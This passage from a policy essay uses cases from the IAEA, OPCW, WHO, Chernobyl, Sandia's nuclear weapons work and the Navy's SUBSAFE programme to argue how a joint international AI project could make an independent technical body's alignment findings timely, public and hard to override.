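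The agency also depends on national intelligence services, especially when it looks for undeclared sites. Under Article VIII of the Statute, members should share whatever information would be helpful "in the judgement of the member", so a government can choose what to hand over and when.

In early 2003 the United States gave the agency documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's experts concluded that they were forgeries, and ElBaradei told the Security Council so on 7 March. The agency had kept bad intelligence out of its finding, but the finding did not stop the American-led invasion, which began less than two weeks later.

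Evidence can also reach inspectors too late. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and the United States did not give the agency its evidence that the building was a nuclear reactor until April 2008. By the time inspectors arrived, Syria had cleared and levelled the site. The Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, and the Security Council took no action.

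Intelligence was more useful at Turquzabad, one of the three undeclared places in Grossi's 2025 report. Israel's prime minister publicly identified it in September 2018, after Israeli agents had stolen an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. Inspectors took their own samples there in early 2019 and found uranium particles, so the agency didn't have to trust Israel about the uranium.

This is a good way to use intelligence, though it doesn't remove every bias. Governments share secrets about their rivals more readily than about their friends, so a set of accurate findings can still give a distorted picture of who is breaking the rules.

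Information may also leak from inspectors to governments. Iran has justified refusing access by claiming that the agency would pass secrets to the countries that attacked Iran. It has not publicly proved this, but there is a precedent from the 1990s, when American intelligence used a separate UN inspection mission in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

A joint AI project would face both kinds of dependence. The member whose laboratories built a system would hold the training records and the model, so the technical body would need its own copies of both. Intelligence about rivals outside the project would be harder to check. In the payoff model, a government that wants to scale up gains support by raising the other members' estimate of *q*, the chance that a rival gets there first. It could do this without lying, by sharing only its most alarming reports. Members should be able to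 question the analysts and ask for contrary evidence. The technical body should keep this intelligence out of its finding about the system, because a rival's progress has no bearing on whether the system is aligned.

### How Russia closed the Syria investigation

A veto ended one of the investigations of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission to examine reported chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war. The mission could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but had no mandate to identify who. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible.

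The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard agent. In 2017 it investigated the release of the nerve agent sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun, which had killed more than 80 people. Its mandate was due to expire that November. On 24 October Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension, arguing that the Council should see the report first. Two days later the mechanism reported that the Syrian government was responsible for the sarin release. Russia vetoed another extension on 16 November. The next day it vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the mandate by 30 days, which twelve of the Council's fifteen members supported, and the mechanism closed.

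Russia raised substantive objections. The investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, which they considered too dangerous, and they relied partly on samples that others had collected. Russia backed an alternative resolution that would have extended the mandate and sent them to the site, but it received only four votes. These objections may have justified further work on one attack, but they were a poor reason to end all the mechanism's investigations. The mechanism needed the Council's approval to continue, so Russia could block its renewal without persuading anyone that the finding was wrong.

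Other governments then moved the work to a body where no state had a veto. In June 2018 the Conference of OPCW member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The same Conference had dismissed Bustani in 2002, under the same two-thirds rule. Russia objected that the decision went beyond the chemical weapons treaty and intruded on the Security Council's powers.

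The new Investigation and Identification Team blamed the Syrian air force for a series of attacks, and in 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights. The Conference can't impose sanctions as the Security Council can, so the move did much more to protect the findings than to enforce them.

In a joint AI project, the technical body's mandate could continue unless a large majority of members voted to end it. The leading state could still vote against an unwelcome finding, but it could not abolish the body by refusing to renew its mandate.

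### The dispute over Douma

The OPCW's most disputed finding concerns an attack that killed 43 people on 7 April 2018 in Douma, a town near Damascus that rebels still held. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed several of its sites a week later, before inspectors had reached the town. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon.

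Leaked documents soon showed that some of the organisation's experts disagreed. Ian Henderson, an engineer and inspector, had studied two gas cylinders found at the scene. He thought they had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest a staged attack. Another inspector, Brendan Whelan, complained that officials had altered a draft report in 2018 so that it misrepresented the evidence. The early draft had noted, for instance, that the victims' reported symptoms did not fit chlorine exposure. The two men's supporters, including Bustani, accuse the organisation of suppressing evidence that would have undermined the case for the Western air strikes.

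The organisation rejects this. In February 2020, investigators it had appointed to look into the leaks reported that Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding mission, and that Whelan had left before it did most of its analysis. The organisation's Director-General, Fernando Arias, said the two had refused to accept that the evidence did not support their views. Henderson disputes the description of his role, pointing out that he inspected the sites in Douma. The organisation also said that his assessment concerned who was responsible, which the mission had no mandate to decide, and that it had kept the document for the new team.

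In January 2023 that team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders. It based this finding on chemical analysis, witness accounts and computer models of the impacts and the spread of the gas. It also examined the theory that someone had staged the scene and found no solid support for it. Russia and the Syrian government rejected the report. After that government fell in December 2024, medics who had publicly denied that a chemical attack took place told reporters that officials had coerced them.

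The evidence for a chlorine attack from the air is now much stronger than the evidence for a staged one. Henderson and Whelan could be wrong about the attack and still have a fair complaint about how the organisation treated their dissent. It published the 2019 report without Henderson's assessment, so most people first saw the assessment as a leak, with no detailed reply. Much of the later argument was about who had officially belonged to the team. The European Food Safety Authority must publish minority views with its opinions, and the same rule would have let readers compare the two analyses of the cylinders from the start.

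Evaluators of AI systems will probably disagree at least as often as weapons inspectors do, and a government that dislikes the majority's verdict will look for a dissenter to quote. The technical body can't prevent this, but it can publish the dissent alongside the majority's answer and list further tests that might resolve the disagreement.

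## Fixing when a finding is made and announced: health emergencies

Even if no government overrides it, a technical body can reach the right conclusion, publish every dissent and still achieve nothing because it reports too late. If assessors deliver a negative alignment verdict a week after a training run ends, the laboratory already has the system, and governments have to decide whether to give up something they have paid for. Disease outbreaks show the danger of delay, since cases can double while experts consider whether to raise the alarm. The country where the outbreak began may prefer a delay, because other countries often respond to an alarm by cutting off travel and trade.

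The World Health Organization (WHO) raises the alarm by declaring a *public health emergency of international concern* under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. A declaration draws money and attention and lets WHO issue temporary recommendations on matters such as screening and travel. Governments can ignore these recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice".

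### Who raises the alarm

The current text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), requires a country to notify WHO of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing the event. WHO's Director-General then decides whether it is one. To qualify, the event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

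If the Director-General thinks an event meets these criteria, Article 12 requires them to consult the affected country. If the two agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee what to recommend. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the committee also gives its view on whether there is an emergency. A government that objects can therefore add this step, but it can't veto the declaration of an emergency.

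Under Article 48, the Director-General picks the committee, mostly from a roster of experts that includes one person at each member state's request. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country. Under Article 49, that country is also invited to present its views but may not ask for a postponement to do so. The committee elects its own chair and writes a brief report, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

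The 48-hour consultation period is the only time limit in the articles on declaring an emergency. The Director-General doesn't have to convene the committee by any particular date, and the committee gives its views only when asked.

### Six declarations

| Emergency | What the committee advised | Declared | Evidence of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | In favour at its first meeting | 25 April 2009 | Some members had industry ties, but a review found no influence |
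| Ebola in West Africa | In favour at its first meeting | 8 August 2014 | Officials' messages discussed political and economic effects |
| Ebola in eastern Congo | Against three times, then in favour | 17 July 2019 | Members openly feared restrictions on travel and trade |
| COVID-19 | Divided, then in favour a week later | 30 January 2020 | China withheld data, and claims of lobbying are unproven |
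| Mpox | Against, then divided with a majority against | 23 July 2022 | None documented |
| Ebola in Congo and Uganda | In favour, two days after the declaration | 17 May 2026 | None documented |

When the procedure was first used, in 2009, the committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. The controversy began after Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an influenza pandemic on 11 June. The declaration triggered expensive vaccine contracts that governments had already signed, and WHO was keeping the names of most committee members secret.

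A year later, Cohen and Carter (2010) investigated links between WHO's advisers and the drug industry in *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*. An accompanying editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, gave the example of an expert who wrote WHO's guidance on antiviral drugs while being paid by the maker of one of them, Tamiflu. In a letter reproduced in Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO's Chan responds to allegations of misconduct on flu pandemic* (2010), Chan replied that WHO had withheld the experts' names to protect them "from commercial or other influences".

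WHO published the experts' names in August 2010, when the pandemic was over. Medical News Today reported that five of the 15 had industry ties, though WHO judged that none of these ties justified excluding anyone. According to Zarocostas (2011), *WHO processes on dealing with a pandemic need to be overhauled*, an independent review found no evidence of attempted or actual commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But the review called WHO's procedures for conflicts of interest inadequate. CIDRAP's *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* reports that the reviewers understood the wish to shield the experts but thought that secrecy had added to the suspicions.

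The best evidence that politics affected the timing comes from West Africa. Guinea's Ebola outbreak became public in March 2014, but the committee didn't meet until 6 August. Its members were unanimous, and Chan declared an emergency two days later, when almost 1,000 people had died. In March 2015 the Associated Press published internal WHO messages showing that officials had discussed a declaration in early June 2014. One memo warned that the affected countries could see a declaration, or even a committee meeting, as a "hostile act". Officials also worried about damaging those countries' economies and disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca.

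WHO denied that politics had delayed the declaration. The messages show that officials expected governments to be angry, but they don't show that any government asked for a delay, and they can't establish the reason for Chan's decision. They do show that a government may cause a delay without asking for one, because officials who expect it to be angry may put off the meeting themselves. In that case, there is no overridden finding for anyone to discover.

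The committee did meet about the outbreak in eastern Congo, but in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019 it advised against declaring an emergency. By June the virus had reached Uganda. The acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, told reporters that a declaration would gain nothing and could do a lot of harm, because other countries might restrict travel and trade. More than 1,600 people had died by 17 July, when Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, declared an emergency after a case appeared in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border.

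There is no public evidence that the Congolese government dictated this advice, and the members' fears were reasonable. But the committee had mixed its finding about the outbreak with a judgment about the effects of announcing it. None of the three criteria concerns whether an alarm would help. The checklist countries use to decide whether to notify WHO even lists a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions as a reason to notify.

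The COVID-19 committee had 15 members, according to one of them (Jee 2020, *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*). On 22 January 2020 they split almost evenly over whether the outbreak was an emergency, and they were still divided the next day. According to WHO's statement, several members thought it was too early for an alarm of such a "restrictive and binary nature". On 30 January the committee was nearly unanimous in favour, and Tedros declared an emergency. Confirmed cases had risen from fewer than 600 to more than 7,800 in that week. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by the first meeting.

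Some of the pressure from China is documented. In recordings from early January 2020, which the Associated Press published that June, WHO officials complained that China wasn't giving them the data they needed. The magazine Der Spiegel reported a German intelligence claim that Xi Jinping had personally asked Tedros to delay a global warning. WHO called this untrue. No public evidence shows that China told committee members how to vote, so their split may simply reflect poor information and an all-or-nothing choice.

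On 23 July 2022, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared mpox an emergency without the committee's support, the first time a Director-General had done so. The committee had advised against a declaration in June and couldn't reach a consensus when it met again on 21 July. Tedros told reporters that nine members had been against and six in favour. Reported cases had grown from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 in a month.

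### Whether the committees apply the criteria consistently

In 2020 Lucia Mullen and colleagues published a review of 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks. They recorded which of the three criteria the committees used in each statement to justify their advice, and how they explained them. The explanations were often vague, the committees applied the criteria inconsistently, and many statements didn't make clear which criteria the outbreak had met. A poor summary doesn't prove that a committee reasoned poorly, but outsiders have to rely on these summaries to detect pressure.

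Different case numbers alone don't prove that WHO's emergency declarations are inconsistent. WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, when there had been fewer than 100 cases that year, but didn't declare one over Ebola in Congo until there had been more than 2,000 cases. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* explains that the polio declaration responded to the virus spreading between countries, which threatened a nearly complete eradication campaign. Such a threat can make even a small number of cases extraordinary.

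Some critics would change the criteria for raising an alarm. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* argues that a country's need for outside help should be a primary condition. This would probably have favoured an earlier alarm in West Africa, where the outbreak quickly overwhelmed weak health systems. The step before an alarm, in which countries decide what to notify, has similar problems. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) tested the checklist for these decisions in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* and concluded that more prescriptive criteria and better training could improve the results.

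### The 2025 amendments and their first test

Governments adopted amendments in June 2024, which took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The most prominent change is a second, higher level of alarm called a *pandemic emergency*. It applies to an international emergency from a communicable disease that has spread widely in several countries, is exceeding the capacity of their health systems and is causing substantial social or economic disruption. The emergency must also require rapid action across governments and societies. The Director-General can declare one before the spread, overload and disruption occur if the risk of them is high.

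The new level doesn't help a committee that wants to give an early, milder warning, as some members wanted to in January 2020. In 2022 the United States proposed an intermediate alert below a full emergency, but the final text doesn't include one. The text also sets no deadline for convening the committee.

Two smaller changes do more to protect findings. The Director-General must now disclose the committee's members and views, so WHO could not keep the membership secret as it did in 2009. If a country refuses WHO's help and the risk is serious enough, WHO now "should" share what it knows with other countries, whereas the earlier wording was "may".

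The amendments bind every country that doesn't reject them in time, much like a new aviation standard. The United States rejected them in July 2025 (Reuters, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025), as did Italy (9colonne, *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*). A few other countries also rejected them, mainly to assert national control over health security, according to the South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries. The American government argued that the amendments could undermine its right to set its own health policy. That seems exaggerated, since WHO's recommendations remain non-binding and the text affirms each country's right to make its own health laws.

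The first new emergency under the amended rules came in May 2026. On 15 May, a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare kind of Ebola, in the Congolese province of Ituri. Uganda had confirmed two cases by the next day. Tedros consulted both governments and declared an emergency on 17 May. WHO (2026) described this as the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening a committee. Two days later, the committee agreed with him that the outbreak was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency.

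WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) applied the three criteria one by one, which answers part of the criticism by Mullen and colleagues. It reported 246 suspected cases in Ituri but only eight confirmed ones, and treated uncertainty about the true size of the outbreak as a reason to act. Its list of what Tedros had considered left out the committee's advice, which Article 12 requires a Director-General to consider, because the committee hadn't met. The article is a little awkward here, because it also says that a Director-General who agrees with the affected countries should ask the committee only about recommendations. If Congo had objected, Tedros would have had to consult the committee first.

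The declaration took two days, but the virus had probably been spreading for a couple of months. Anderson (2026), in *WHO*, explains why it was detected late. Ituri was at war, samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa, and health workers mistook early symptoms for malaria or typhoid. The usual test was designed for a more common kind of Ebola and missed this one. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said WHO had been "a little late". Tedros replied that countries detect outbreaks and WHO only supports them.

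Raising the alarm quickly didn't contain the epidemic. By 17 November Congo had reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO (2026). A prompt alarm can't make up for late detection, or for a weak response in a war zone where doctors have no approved vaccine. The United States also barred Congolese and Ugandan citizens from entering, although WHO had advised countries not to restrict travel. If governments can impose such bans with few consequences for themselves, the next country with an outbreak will still have a reason to want the alarm delayed.

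### Levels, deadlines and publicity

A single alarm is easy to understand, but its heavy consequences can make experts hesitate to raise it, as they did over COVID-19. Graded levels allow an early warning with milder consequences, but they also let committee members under pressure choose the lower level and say that they have warned everyone. A scale also has to measure the right thing. In 2009 WHO already had a six-phase pandemic scale, but it tracked how far influenza had spread, not how severe it was, so the highest phase triggered vaccine contracts for a fairly mild disease.

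Discretion over timing is useful when evidence arrives unpredictably, but it was also the weakness in West Africa, where the experts could not give an opinion until someone called a meeting. A fixed timetable would suit outbreaks badly, but requiring a meeting after a specified event might work. For instance, WHO could be required to convene the committee within three days of confirmed spread to a second country. The committee might still meet too early to be sure, so it would need to be able to report that the evidence is insufficient and set a date to review it again.

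Confidentiality may help experts speak more freely, because governments and companies can't identify them. But hiding the members' names in 2009 mostly protected WHO from questions about conflicts of interest. A better compromise would be to publish the names, the vote count and the arguments on each side immediately, without saying who voted which way. WHO did part of this with mpox. The Regulations already give members of a different panel, the Review Committee, the right to attach a signed dissent to its report, but require only a "brief summary report" from the Emergency Committee.

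The last choice is whether a committee or one accountable official should decide. Tedros acted against most of his advisers in 2022 and before consulting them in 2026, and both times the speed was probably worthwhile. But in 2014 the same concentration of power meant that one office could keep the question from the experts. Unlike the experts, the Director-General also needs governments' votes for a second term. One solution is to let either the official or, say, a third of the committee raise the alarm, and require both to agree to lift it. This would produce more false alarms. How many are tolerable depends on the harm an alarm does, which for an outbreak includes real losses to poor countries.

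A second organisation can also declare an emergency. *From PHEIC to PHECs* describes the separate emergency declarations of Africa's public health agency, the Africa CDC. In August 2024 it declared a continental emergency over mpox, one day before WHO declared its own. Having a second organisation that can do this makes it harder for a member state to keep an outbreak quiet by pressuring just one, although disagreement between the two might cause confusion.

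### Why an AI finding should come before the training run

AI developers know when a training run will start because they have to reserve chips and electricity months ahead. A joint AI project can therefore set a date in advance for the technical body's finding, which WHO can't do for an unknown virus. The natural date is before the run begins.

Suppose the tests take two months and the training run takes three. Assessors who start on the same day as the engineers will report when the run is about two-thirds complete. By then the project will have spent most of the money, and the partly trained model may already be worth stealing or dangerous to use inside the laboratory.

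The spending also changes how much danger a state will accept. In the payoff model, suppose the run costs 6, which the state pays whether or not a catastrophe follows. Before the run, this cost lowers the cut-off from about 3.5% to about 2.9%, so the state that distrusts the verdict and puts the danger at about 3% waits. After the run, the money is gone whatever the state does next, so the cut-off returns to 3.5% and the same state deploys the system, although it has learned nothing new about the danger.

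Assessors can't test a system before it is trained, but they can examine its predecessor, the training plan, the security of the data centre and the methods for monitoring the model as it learns. This evidence is indirect, so the project would need further findings at set points during the run and before deployment. If the assessors can't say anything reassuring about a planned system, that is a good reason to delay training it.

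The start of a training run works as a trigger for review only if engineers can't redefine it. A laboratory might describe a scale-up as a continuation of an earlier run, or divide it into several small runs. The trigger should therefore be something outsiders can measure, such as the total computation used to train a model and its predecessors. This trigger would still miss some dangers, much as the standard Ebola test missed the Bundibugyo virus, so assessors should also be able to start a review themselves.

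The project also has to decide what happens when no finding is made. If WHO's Director-General doesn't declare an outbreak an international emergency, ordinary travel and trade continue, which helps whoever wants to avoid an alarm. A joint AI project should have the opposite default, as medicines law does, and withhold approval when there is no finding. A government in a hurry would then gain nothing by denying the technical body staff or evidence.

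A member that wants to hold the others back could keep the technical body from ever reporting. A deadline for the assessors would limit this risk. They might have ten days to list anything missing from the engineers' file, then sixty days from receiving it to deliver a finding. If they missed the deadline, the run would stay on hold, but a reserve panel that the governments had appointed in advance would take over the file. The assessors would have to publish their reasons for the delay.

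Approvals should also expire. WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, which prevents emergency measures from continuing out of habit. For AI, approval to continue a run should lapse instead, perhaps at each planned checkpoint, so that the engineers have to stop unless the assessors have reviewed the new evidence and renewed the approval.

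## Protecting adverse findings inside secret national-security programmes

Even a finding made well before a training run can do no good if only the people running the project know about it. Governments that regard frontier AI as vital to their security would probably classify much of a joint project, including the model, the training methods and some of the tests. They would have good reason to, since a detailed account of how a system evaded its controls could help someone misuse it. But publication, open dissent and lawsuits all depend on outsiders being able to see the finding.

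Few people can check a secret finding, and most of them work for the programme. The secrecy usually exists because of a rival, so there is always an argument for hurrying. Dissent is also riskier than elsewhere. An American weapons scientist who loses a security clearance can't simply move to another employer, because similar jobs require a clearance too. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals may not examine whether the government had good grounds for denying a clearance.

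### A reactor that could speed up during an emergency shutdown

The Soviet RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, used graphite to sustain its chain reaction and water to cool it. Water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going, and steam absorbs far fewer, so boiling more of the water could speed up the reaction and cause still more boiling. According to the design documents, steam would slow the reaction. In practice, its effect shifted to strongly speeding up the reaction as the fuel aged and operators removed the extra absorbers that came with a fresh core. At normal power other effects outweighed this one, but the designers had made no calculations for power levels below half.

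The control rods had a separate defect. Each had graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When operators raised a rod fully, about 1.25 metres of water remained in the channel beneath the graphite. Lowering the rod replaced that water with graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

How much this mattered depended on the *operating reactivity margin*, roughly the amount of absorber still in the core, measured in control rods. Soviet analysts later calculated that an emergency shutdown with a margin of about 30 rods would brake the reaction strongly. At 15, the minimum under the rules, it would brake the reaction only weakly for the first six seconds, and at seven it would accelerate the reaction for the first eight. These figures come from a Soviet commission's report printed with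 *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group.

Soviet engineers had several warnings. On 30 November 1975, an accident at an RBMK reactor in Leningrad released radioactive material. A commission later recognised that the design was at fault and in 1976 recommended work on a faster emergency shutdown system. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, and nobody told the managers of other RBMK plants about the design fault. The designers enriched the fuel and added some automatic controls, but the slow control rods remained.

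In late 1983 engineers measured the rod effect directly while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other at Chernobyl. The Chernobyl reactor, Unit 4, exploded less than two and a half years later. The website Forgotten Chernobyl describes a letter of 2 February 1984 in which the Ignalina operators reported the effect to Moscow, the Kurchatov Institute and other plants, including Chernobyl. They addressed it to numbered post boxes, which Soviet organisations used to keep their locations secret. The chief designer recommended that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods at a time and promised design changes. Neither the limit nor the changes followed, apparently because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

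Secrecy therefore explains only part of the failure. The warning did reach some of the right organisations, but nobody had to act on it, and the operators in the control room didn't understand the danger. After the Leningrad accident the authorities had told plants to shut a reactor down if its margin fell below 15 rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl, wrote in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that plant staff thought this rule was meant to keep power evenly distributed across the core. They didn't know that the emergency shutdown also depended on the margin. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

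On 26 April 1986 the operators began an electrical test at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700, with almost all the control rods withdrawn. Shortly after someone triggered the emergency shutdown, a surge of power destroyed the reactor. The IAEA group could not establish for certain what started the surge, but thought the rods had probably contributed decisively.

### How the first account of Chernobyl changed

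In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the Chernobyl accident by breaking a series of rules. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group found this plausible and based its first report, INSAG-1, on it. Western nuclear experts who wanted to reassure the public about their own reactors also endorsed the emphasis on human error, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

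The Soviet experts had not mentioned the defect in the rods. Foreign analysts came upon it when they tried to reproduce the surge and some found that the steam effect alone was too weak. They suggested that the rods had added to it, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. INSAG-7 then corrected much of the first account:

| First account, 1986 | Revised account, 1992 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts | There was no such rule, though there should have been |
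| Operators broke the rules by disabling the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| An automatic shutdown that operators had blocked would have saved the reactor | It might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
| Operators let the margin fall too low | They did, but the margin mattered for reasons they did not know |

The advisory group still called some of the operators' actions "most ill judged", especially changing the test on the spot. Dyatlov, who went to prison over the accident, complained in Nuclear Engineering International that even the revised account contained technical errors about the cooling water. He had an interest in shifting the blame, but he had been right that the first account was unfair to the operators.

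The advisory group was international and had no obvious reason to protect the Soviet designers, but it reached the wrong conclusion because the government that controlled the evidence left out the most important fact. The assessors in a joint AI project could make the same mistake if the leading laboratory gave them a summary of a training run instead of the full records.

### Sandia's warnings about American nuclear weapons

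American engineers had better ways to dissent, yet they needed more than fifteen years to get one type of missile taken off bombers on alert. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, had found that a crash or fire could make a weapon's electrical system behave unpredictably. Charred circuit boards can conduct electricity, for example, so a current might reach the detonators by a route nobody had designed. Since 1968 the official standard had been that an accident should have no more than a one in a million chance of setting off a nuclear explosion.

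*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), an expert panel's report for the House Armed Services Committee, describes the remedy Sandia had by 1972. Engineers isolate the firing circuit and put two switches, called *strong links*, in its path. One closes only when it receives a coded signal from the crew, and the other only when it senses the motion of a real flight. The engineers also include a *weak link*, a part that breaks in a fire and leaves the weapon unable to arm.

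Retrofitting old weapons with this system proved much harder than inventing it. Stevens, who had managed Sandia's nuclear safety department, recounts the effort in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) and admits that others may interpret the events differently. Resistance came first from within Sandia, where some vice-presidents argued at a briefing in February 1974 that a retrofit would imply that the laboratory had been imperfect, and that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway.

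Another vice-president, Glenn Fowler, sent the government the warning in writing that November. He recommended retiring or retrofitting the suspect weapons and telling the Secretary of Defense about the risk. In the meantime, he wanted the military to carry the weapons on alert aircraft only where national security absolutely required it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reproduces what appears to be this letter. Its list of weapons reviewed includes the warhead of the SRAM, a short-range missile that bombers carried.

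Stevens describes the official response as mostly delay, through demands for detailed safety studies of each weapon. Sandia gave about 245 briefings between January 1975 and mid-1985, with burned circuit boards on display, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had attended one, including some senior officers and officials. Secrecy kept the finding from the public, and nobody who heard it had to reply. A presidential task group complained in 1985 that modifications had begun only in 1984, although engineers had identified the technical means in 1973.

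The SRAM was still on alert aircraft in 1988. That February Robert Peurifoy, the Sandia vice-president who had proposed the retrofits, asked a senior Energy Department official to arrange a briefing for the council that oversaw nuclear weapons. He received no reply. Sandia's president then signed a letter about the weapons, after softening the draft and addressing it to a lower-ranking official to preserve good relations. That letter also went unanswered.

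Things finally changed, partly through luck. Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in April 1989 while campaigning for a colleague, heard Peurifoy's briefing and asked whether the new Secretary of Energy knew about the problem. Glenn then raised it with the Secretary. In spring 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told Congress they were concerned, and on 25 May The Washington Post reported the dispute. Within weeks, Congress had appointed a panel of three physicists under Sidney Drell, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had temporarily taken the missiles off the bombers. He made the order permanent in December.

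There were reasons to delay retrofitting older weapons. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, the weapons physicist Ray Kidder called the safety record "remarkably good", and no American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. Retrofits also diverted money and engineers from the new, safer weapons meant to replace the older ones.

But a clean record is weak evidence about a risk this small. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Even if every one had been a fair test, 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of an explosion was below about 9% per accident. The standard was 90,000 times stricter. Engineers could judge whether a weapon met it only by studying how its parts behaved in fires and crashes, as Sandia had done.

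Drell's panel was worried that serious problems had been known for at least a decade and left unattended. In its report to the House Armed Services Committee, the panel argued that in any dispute a weapon should have to be proven safe, and that a lack of evidence that it was unsafe was not enough. This is close to judging an AI system by the upper bound of its estimated risk. The panel also wanted "red teams" to challenge each weapon's design. Their members would not belong to the team developing the weapon, and they would be able to take unresolved disagreements directly to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy.

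The government had mostly resolved the panel's concerns by 1995, partly by retiring weapons, according to *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, an assessment by the campaign group Los Alamos Study Group. The end of the Cold War made those retirements much easier, so they don't show that the red teams would have prevailed before then.

### What the Navy did after losing the Thresher

The US Navy built a more durable arrangement during the Cold War. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room, though some later analysts blame an electrical failure.

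Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the submarine *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, shipyard workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests must not delay the vessel. They found that about 14% were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints could have been defective, but the yard neither tested the rest nor kept the submarine in port.

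The Navy restricted how deep its submarines could dive and, within months, created a certification programme called SUBSAFE. It covers the parts that keep water out of a submarine and those that help it recover from flooding. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. A *technical authority*, whose engineers don't answer to that manager, sets the requirements and decides whether to allow an exception. A safety and quality office checks that everyone has complied. The manager can choose among solutions the engineers find acceptable, but can't waive a requirement to save time.

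Certification depends on *objective quality evidence*, facts about the work that someone else can verify. For a weld, this might include the origin of the metal, the welder's qualifications and the inspection results. If the records are missing, the weld doesn't count as sound, however good it looks. Auditors examine each submarine before it goes to sea, and regularly inspect the shipyards and the Navy's headquarters. Some auditors come from other shipyards, so they understand the work but didn't do the work they are checking.

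The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard, was not certified because the Navy had postponed the necessary work. From the end of the Second World War through 1963, the Navy lost three submarines, including *Thresher*, or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by 2026.

No SUBSAFE-certified submarine has sunk in more than sixty years, which is good evidence that a strict safety programme can survive inside a secret and competitive one. SUBSAFE can't account for all of the improvement, because the two earlier losses involved a battery explosion and a collision, which it wasn't designed to prevent. Its narrow scope also leaves other gaps. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to USS *Miami* and damaged it so badly that the Navy scrapped it.

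### Why the Navy accepted the limits, and what NASA borrowed

The Navy could not hide the loss of 129 people, and it bore that loss itself. In the payoff model, *L* was its own crews and ships, while *G* was only the advantage of sending a submarine to sea a little earlier. Delaying one vessel also left the rest of the fleet in service. The engineers and auditors were already inside the Navy, so officers didn't have to reveal secrets to outsiders or give them a veto. The physics was understood well enough to write requirements that everyone could follow.

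The bomber weapons lacked most of these advantages. No accident had yet caused a nuclear explosion, and removing the SRAM meant giving up a capability the Air Force valued. A joint AI project would be in a similar position unless a serious but survivable accident came first. The hacking incidents of 2026 may be the closest to such an accident so far, although they did far less damage than the loss of *Thresher*.

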